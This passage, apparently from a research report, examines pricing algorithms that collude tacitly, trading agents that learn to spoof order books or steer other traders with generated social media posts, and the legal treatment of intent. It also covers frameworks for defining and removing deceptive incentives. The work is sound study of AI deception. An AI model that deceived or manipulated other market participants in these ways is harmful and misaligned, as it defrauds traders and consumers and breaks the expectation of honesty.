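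Brown and MacKay also considered markets in which every seller uses software that responds to rivals' prices. In such markets, even simple rules that multiply a rival's price or add to it can support prices up to the monopoly level, without any scheme to punish sellers for cutting prices. Badly chosen rules can push prices far above that level. In 2011, one bookseller on Amazon priced a book about flies at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the book's price reached nearly $24 million.

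### What researchers cannot learn from prices

The German results fit several of the earlier explanations. Two learning agents may have learned to retaliate against price cuts, or both stations may have bought software with a built-in rule to match them. The stations may also have bought their software from the same supplier. The economist Joseph Harrington (2024) notes that stations across Germany adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If competing stations used its software, the supplier's design or its access to their data might have aligned their prices without either station's software learning to respond to an independent rival.

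According to Clark and Ershov, the suppliers mention machine learning in their promotional material and say that most customers let the software run without human intervention. Advertising is weak evidence of what a program does, especially when "AI" helps to sell it. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities conduct a census of the software that petrol stations use, which would at least show whether local rivals share a supplier.

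The size of a price rise is also a poor guide to its cause. Clark and Ershov note that the German increases are in line with estimates for petrol stations whose owners coordinated. In Melbourne, the largest fuel retailers coordinated prices through a private information-sharing platform, and margins rose by about 30 per cent over seven years, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*. That increase is close to the German one and did not require software that learns.

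To identify the cause, investigators would need the programs, the dates companies installed them, and records of their training. They could then run the tests that researchers use on simulated sellers, such as freezing a policy and forcing a price cut. Assad and colleagues write that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software companies or petrol brands in their study.

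### Spoofing cases and the problem of intent

Byrd reports that the CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including a record $920 million settlement. That settlement was with JPMorgan Chase, whose traders had placed misleading orders in precious-metals and Treasury futures for years. Byrd also cites evidence of widespread spoofing in Korea Exchange data.

Unlike academic researchers, investigators in these cases can find out who placed each order. But they cannot tell from trading records alone, even complete ones, whether a person planned the strategy or a program learned it.

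Prosecutors had better evidence of intent in the case of Michael Coscia, whose program traded crude oil and other futures. A jury convicted him in 2015, in the first criminal trial under the US spoofing ban. The software's programmer testified that Coscia wanted it to act like a decoy, and an appeals court cited this testimony when it upheld the conviction in 2017. In the JPMorgan case, too, people had chosen to place the misleading orders. Neither case settles what would happen if a company had told its agent only to make a profit and the agent had learned to use decoy orders by itself.

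Because the CFTC does not count recklessness as spoofing, a company that trained an agent like Byrd's in good faith could argue that nobody there had the required intent. This argument weakens once staff have seen the agent repeatedly place large bids, sell, and cancel, because continuing to run it begins to look like a decision to spoof. A company might therefore be legally safer if it never examined its agent's orders, which is a poor incentive for a law to create.

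Other US rules reduce this incentive. The CFTC's 2011 Rule 180.1 prohibits traders from "intentionally or recklessly" using manipulative and deceptive schemes. A company that ignored obvious signs of deception might break this rule even if it did not violate the spoofing ban. The CFTC would still have to show that the company was reckless, which is harder if the company did not expect its agent to learn spoofing.

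European law puts more weight on effects. Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines market manipulation to include placing an order that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and it expressly covers orders from algorithmic trading strategies. A trader can defend an order by showing that the reasons for it were legitimate and that it followed an accepted market practice, but the regulator does not have to prove intent. Intent does matter for criminal charges, which a separate EU directive requires for serious cases. EU rules also require trading firms to have controls that stop their systems from being used for market abuse, so a firm cannot leave an agent unexamined.

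García Arenas's market maker might escape the US ban when it prefers its large false order to fill, but a European regulator could ask instead whether the order misled other traders. The company could reply that the order was genuine because it was willing to have it filled. That defence is less convincing because the algorithm chose a large order for its effect on the order book.

### Cartel law without an agreement

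Using software makes little difference under cartel law when people have already agreed on prices. In *United States v. Topkins*, which Friberg describes, David Topkins and other sellers of posters on Amazon agreed on prices directly and then used pricing algorithms to apply them. Topkins wrote some of the code. Prosecutors could treat this as ordinary price-fixing.

Separate learning agents raise a harder problem, because their owners may never have been in contact. Clark and Ershov write that a company that adopts pricing software on its own would not violate competition law in most jurisdictions, even if tacit collusion follows. They say authorities look for communication instead of high prices because it is difficult to prove that collusion caused a high price, and because the rules people follow when they collude are hidden in their heads. Fairness is also a problem, because a company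 that has agreed to nothing needs to know how to obey the law, and no sensible business could follow an instruction to ignore its rival's likely response.

Clark and Ershov's second reason applies less to software, because investigators can test its pricing rules. Some economists have therefore proposed prohibiting particular pricing rules as well as agreements. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested that if evidence of harm grew, the law might require companies to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement, and might extend liability to outside developers.

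A ban on learned collusion would not cover some of the effects in this section. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue that algorithms can raise prices without collusion, as in the example of the fast and slow sellers, and that this separate harm needs its own policy response. The argument has force, since customers lose the same amount from a higher price whether or not collusion caused it. But the remedy would have to regulate how quickly companies may react to each other, and faster reactions can also lower prices, as they did at first on Amazon.

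### RealPage and shared software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants began suing the company and its customers in 2022, and Clark and Ershov counted more than 20 lawsuits by mid-2023. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and several states also sued RealPage. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their rents and leases, and that the company used the data to recommend rents to all of them.

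This is closer to a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement than to the simulations of Calvano and colleagues. In such an arrangement, competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a common partner (the hub) and need not talk to each other. A court can examine the landlords' contracts and data exchange as a possible agreement, but there is nothing comparable to examine when two Q-learning sellers know only each other's public prices.

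In November 2025 the Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage, which did not admit wrongdoing. Its terms bar the software from using competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, but RealPage may still train its models on such data that is at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that discouraged price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. By then, many landlords had separately settled the tenants' claims for more than $141 million in total.

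The settlement deals with the flow of information between competitors. It would not stop a landlord's own agent from learning, through public rents and the landlord's vacancies, that price cuts lead to price wars. A program that learns could come to avoid price cuts through experience, even after designers remove the built-in features that discouraged them.

A case about Las Vegas hotels shows that liability for using the same pricing software can depend heavily on whether competitors share confidential data through it. Guests accused the hotels of using one such product, Rainmaker, to keep room rates high. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for the hotels and the software company. The guests had not shown that the software passed one hotel's confidential information to another, and the court held that the hotels' separate licences for the same product did not restrain trade.

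| How companies use the software | Example | What connects the competitors |
|---|---|---|
| To apply prices that people have agreed | Poster sellers on Amazon | A direct agreement |
| To get advice based on each other's confidential data | Landlords and RealPage, as the government alleged | Shared data and a common supplier |
| To get advice from the same product, without shared confidential data | Las Vegas hotels | A common supplier |
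| To learn prices separately | Sellers in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues | Each other's visible prices |

### The California and New York statutes

Two states passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to all industries. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing someone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends.

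If two companies each developed their own learning agent, the agents would fall outside the definition of a common algorithm. If both bought the same agent from one supplier, the definition could apply, but a plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or coercion, which independent learning alone does not establish.

Another part of the California law may matter more for learned conduct. Plaintiffs in state antitrust cases no longer have to plead facts that tend to rule out independent action. If agents in a market learned separately to charge high prices, those prices might look just like the result of a conspiracy, and more such cases could now survive an early motion to dismiss. The plaintiffs could then demand the software and its training records. They would still lose if those records showed that each company had acted alone, but a court would have examined evidence missing from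 the field studies.

New York's law, in effect since 15 December 2025, covers only residential rents. It applies to software that collects information such as rents or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyses it, and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who sets rents using these recommendations can be liable for acting knowingly or with reckless disregard. This reduces the difficulty of proving intent, but the law is aimed at software that coordinates landlords. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it restricts free speech.

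### Testing software that learns alone

If the law covered independent learning, authorities would need a test to identify it. Harrington suggested in 2018 that, in a simple market like the one Calvano and colleagues studied, the law could prohibit pricing algorithms that respond to a rival's past prices. He did not recommend this for real markets, where companies have many legitimate reasons to watch their competitors. Courthoud shows that the rule could fail even in the simple market, because his sellers learned schemes that kept prices high even though each saw only its own past prices.

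Courthoud proposes retraining one seller's software while its rivals' policies stay fixed. In his simulations, a retrained seller in a competitive market found no more profitable strategy, while one in a collusive market learned to exploit its rivals. Retraining in a live market would be expensive and would require control over every competitor's software, so he developed a version that retrains a copy of one company's software on that company's recent records.

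Courthoud treats a profitable way to exploit a rival as a sign of collusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same weakness in their trained sellers but took it as a sign that threats were not holding prices up. Courthoud's test may therefore catch sellers that have only failed to learn. It could also miss the most effective colluders. If two sellers use win-stay, lose-shift and value the future enough, neither can gain by changing its policy, so retraining would find nothing. An audit of each seller's regret would flag these sellers.

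Telling pricing software to obey the law may not stop it from colluding. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which language-model sellers chose how much to produce. A prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did. A company that relied on such an instruction could show that it had not intended to collude, even though its customers still paid collusive prices.

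## What a narrowly defined task did and did not limit

Byrd's trading agent distinguished at most 128 situations, described by seven yes-or-no facts, and chose among six actions, so its table held at most 768 numbers. Byrd let it own only a fixed quantity of stock, which kept it from increasing its bets. Its waiting orders could only be bids, so it could not place false offers to sell. The sellers in the study by Calvano and colleagues could only set a price.

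These limits kept the agents to actions their designers had made possible. But the agents could still profit by changing what other traders and sellers did, because those changes happened inside the one market that determined their reward.

### Incentives on the way to a reward

A causal influence diagram is a map of what affects what when an agent makes a decision. It has a node for the decision, a node for the reward and nodes for the variables in between, joined by arrows from cause to effect. For a spoof, the chain is

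false bid → displayed book → other traders' estimate of demand → their bids → agent's sale price → reward.

For a seller, one arrow runs directly from its price to its profit in the same round. A slower route goes through the rival:

own price → rival's next price → own next profit → reward.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. An agent has an incentive to control a variable X if changing only X, from its value under a best policy to the value some other decision would have given it, would change the expected reward. This must hold for every best policy.

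In the opening example of a spoof, a false bid led other traders to raise their bids from $100.00 to $100.03, and the spoofer sold 100 shares for $10,003. At the original bids, the same 100 shares would have sold for $10,000, so the spoofer has an incentive to control the other traders' bids. In the $4-to-$6 market, suppose B answers a price cut by charging $4 instead of $6, while A's price stays at $6. A's next profit falls from $36 to $24, so A has an incentive to control B's next price.

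Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. Both chains contain such a path. If traders ignore the order book, the arrow from the book to their estimate disappears, and so does the incentive to mislead them. The path test also shows what Calvano and colleagues changed when they removed their sellers' memory or patience. A frozen rival without memory cannot base its next price on the seller's last one, and a seller without patience gets no reward from its next profit. Each change breaks the slower route in a different place, and prices fell both times.

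A rival that is still learning is harder to represent in a causal diagram. Even without memory, it reacts to a price cut, because the cut lowers its profit and so changes the values in its table. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time.

The test is also coarse, because the diagram cannot show which of the two incentives is stronger. Byrd's restricted learner could only trade immediately, but its purchases used up sell orders and so tilted the order book too. The path therefore exists for both this learner and the spoofer, although the spoofer did other traders far more harm. An incentive also does not guarantee that an agent will act on it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions limited data and insufficient training among the reasons an agent may not.

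### What the agents represented

The studies provide very unequal support for three claims: that an agent profits through other people's beliefs, that it represents those beliefs, and that it has aims beyond its task. It is easy to assume that each claim follows from the one before.

The simulations support the first claim well. False orders distorted the explicit estimates that Wang and colleagues' belief learners calculated, and Byrd's learner took money from traders who forecast prices from the order book. Nothing supports the second claim for the Q-learning agents. The values in their tables reflect how others tend to respond, but not what others think. Language-model sellers differ because they write notes about rivals and price wars, and Fish and colleagues changed the sellers' prices slightly by replacing those notes.

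In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd gave an agent a way to influence beliefs through words. Each time the agent acted, a neural network chose how many shares to trade and a sentiment score between −1 and 1. A separate language model turned the score into a social media post about the stock, so a score close to 1 could produce a post announcing that Apple was about to soar. Another trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their sentiment. The agent's only instruction was to maximise its reward, and in Byrd's words, it "did not know what its actions meant".

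With posting switched on, the agent's average profit rose from $533 to $803, and Byrd concludes that it learned to steer the other trader. The evidence is weaker than the 50 per cent rise suggests. Byrd measured profits on the same hour of trading that the agent had trained on. The standard error of the $270 difference would be about $200 if the 180 trials in each condition were independent, but both conditions replayed the same trading days, which may make the comparison more precise. The trader who read the posts lost only about $2.45 more than with posting switched off, so nearly all the agent's extra profit must have come from the replayed historical orders, which cannot respond to a post. The posts might still have helped if the reader's trades moved the price at which the agent dealt with everyone else. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen sentiment would test whether they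 did.

No study supports the third claim, but none could have. An agent whose only actions are orders in one market would look the same whether or not it had some further aim, because it could not have acted on that aim.

### Intention and deception without a mind

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that can apply to software. An agent intends an outcome of its action if an alternative action would have been just as good for it, had the alternative been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. If other traders were certain to bid $100.03 anyway, an honest sale would earn the spoofer just as much, without the risk of having to buy 2,000 shares. The spoofer therefore intended to raise their bids. Bystanders' gains in Byrd's market were a side effect, because guaranteeing those gains would not have made honest trading any more attractive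 to the agent.

The definition has two versions, which give different results for Byrd's agent. In the subjective version, an agent can intend only what its action causes in its own model of the world. Byrd's agent has no variable for other traders' bids, so it cannot intend to raise them. At most, it could intend to reach the state in which selling meets its profit target.

In the behavioural version, a researcher guarantees the outcome and observes whether the agent changes what it does. This requires no knowledge of the agent's model. Ward and colleagues apply this test to agents from earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had always found the coin at the far end during training. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another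 agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route.

Byrd did not run a similar test, but a researcher could do so by holding the other traders' bids high enough that selling already met the profit target. If the agent then sold without placing any waiting bids, it would count as normally placing them to raise the price. If it placed them anyway, it would have learned a routine that happens to be profitable. Ward and colleagues prove that their two versions agree for an agent that would find the best policy after any change to its environment, but Byrd's agent, a frozen table of 768 numbers, would not adapt in this way.

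Deception requires more than intention. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition from an earlier paper by Ward and others, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. One agent deceives another about a claim if

- it intentionally causes the other's decision,
- the other believes the claim and the claim is false, and
- it does not believe the claim itself.

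Belief is also defined by behaviour here. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would if it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the claim to be false.

The spoofer's bid suggests that whoever placed it wants the shares. The spoofer meets the last condition, that the deceiver does not believe the claim, because it does not respond to the claim at all. The condition that the victim believes the claim is harder to meet. A human trader who learned that the bid was false would stop raising their own, and so holds a false belief. Byrd's order-book traders follow a fixed rule that cannot take into account whether the bid is false, so they would act the same way regardless. Strictly speaking, they believe nothing about the bid and the agent that took their money did not deceive them, though the same policy could deceive people on a real exchange.

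The definitions also conflict over the relaxed market maker that García Arenas models. When it welcomes a fill, it may fall outside both the US ban and the thesis's own definition of spoofing. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it does intend to tilt the book, since a one-share bid would serve it as well as a large one if it were sure to tilt the book equally. Their definition seems the better way to classify the conduct, because the market maker misleads other traders whether or not it welcomes a fill.

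Carroll and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a system has intent only if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. Looking up the highest number in a table hardly qualifies. They reasonably worry that a definition without intent would count a single random act during exploration as manipulation. But a frozen policy that repeats the same sequence whenever it is profitable is not acting at random, even though it does no planning. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, argues that legal tests of intent should depend as little as possible on how an AI system works. This favours behavioural tests, which a court could apply to a table and a neural network alike.

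### Bounded tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that very capable AI could consist of many services that perform particular tasks, rather than a single agent with open-ended goals. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name, Drexler described such systems as doing what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". Drexler argues in the 2019 report that strong optimisation for a bounded task can constrain a system's behaviour, and that collusion among AI systems is fragile. But Drexler also warns that services can do harm, since optimising an adviser for results favours manipulating the client's decisions.

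The market experiments support part of this. The agents' conduct depended on particular features, such as waiting orders or a memory of past prices, which designers could remove. Most Q-learning sellers also stopped cooperating when researchers paired them with sellers they had not trained with, as one would expect if collusion is fragile. However, language models from different developers reached high prices together, and Werner's best two-seller algorithms had all learned the same cooperative rule, so collusion may become less fragile as methods improve.

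Limiting how far ahead an agent's task extends does more to prevent tacit collusion than spoofing. A seller whose task ended after each round would have no reason to fear retaliation for cutting its price. Spoofing works over a much shorter period. García Arenas's market maker gains from a large order only at its next decision, half a second later. A time limit strict enough to remove that gain would also remove much of the reason to manage inventory, which is an ordinary part of market making.

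An agent with limited resources could still do disproportionate harm. Byrd's agent could hold only a fixed quantity of stock, but the traders it misled lost far more than it gained.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) assigns its lowest risk level to Solly, an agent that learned to play a small version of Liar's Poker at the level of elite human players. A bid in that game is a claim about one's hand, and Solly bids in ways that give opponents false beliefs. A false bid on an exchange works in much the same way, but poker players have agreed to a game of bluffing, and only they bear the losses. Few actions and a simple objective are therefore not enough to make an agent low-risk, because the risk also depends on who is affected by those actions.

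### Removing or hiding the incentive

Designers can try to remove an agent's incentive to influence people, for example by restricting what the agent can do, or they can hide that incentive. Carroll and colleagues use "hiding" to mean optimising the agent in a model where its outputs do not affect certain variables, even though they do in reality.

Removing actions is simple, but it also removes their honest uses. Byrd's restricted agent, for example, could not place waiting orders, even honest ones. The protection lasts only while the agent has few actions available. The agent that could post on social media could also influence other traders' decisions through its posts, and no restriction on its orders would have prevented that.

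*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove an agent's incentive to manipulate "delicate" variables, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. One of the paper's examples is the market price of an asset, since deliberately influencing it may be illegal. Under a path-specific objective, the agent earns reward only for effects that do not pass through the delicate variable. To calculate this reward, the designer replaces the variable with a value that the agent's action cannot affect. That value can come from a simulation under a trusted policy, a forecast of how the variable usually develops, or the variable's present level.

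In the spoofing example, the designer would value the sale at the $100.00 that other traders would have bid without the false order. The false order would then earn nothing and still cost a fee. In the $4-to-$6 market, the designer would treat B's future prices as independent of A's, so A would charge whatever earned the most in the current round. If two sellers trained this way learned correctly, they could settle only at $4. But Banchio and Mantegazza's sellers reached high prices through correlated errors, even though they had no incentive to influence each other.

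Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path unless the person falls in by accident. A trading agent trained this way would have no incentive to tilt the order book, but it would still sell into a book that somebody else had tilted, as García Arenas's cautious market maker did.

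A path-specific objective would be difficult to apply to a real market. An honest offer to sell also works by influencing people, because buyers see a good price and take it. The objective would have to keep this effect while ignoring what the same people infer about supply from the size of the order, and both effects pass through the same displayed order book. An objective that ignored both effects could leave the agent with nothing to learn. Sahbane and colleagues built a game in which one player could earn a reward only through another player's decision, and the agent with a path-specific objective learned nothing.

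They had more success with shielding, in which a program checks each new policy for deception and rejects any that fail. The shielded agent learned the best honest policy. But the method needs a safe policy to start from, and their program checked every possible situation, which would be impractical in a large market. Byrd's spoofing detector was a similar method that needed less computation, but it left the order-book traders with heavy losses.

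The objective is also hard to estimate. Farquhar and colleagues show that beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects it requires, so the designer must rely on a simulator or further assumptions. The method also does not prevent side effects. In their simulation of a content recommender, it slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Likewise, a large order from someone who intends to buy the shares can mislead traders who read the order book.

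Training against fixed behaviour is the most practical version because firms already do it when they test strategies on recorded prices. Mizuta's search found no pump and dump when it used fixed behaviour. A seller trained on a record of a rival charging $6 would learn to charge $4.50. If the rival then trained on that price, it would choose about $4.13, and further rounds would bring both prices close to $4.

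This protection ends if the agent keeps learning after deployment, when people do react. It can also fail if the agent never learns again. Carroll and colleagues point out that repeatedly retraining recommender systems and adjusting their settings may favour manipulative strategies that no single training run rewards. A trading firm could produce the same effect by training twenty agents on recorded data and keeping the one that earned most on the live exchange. If one of them happened to place its orders in a misleading way, the firm would be likely to choose it.
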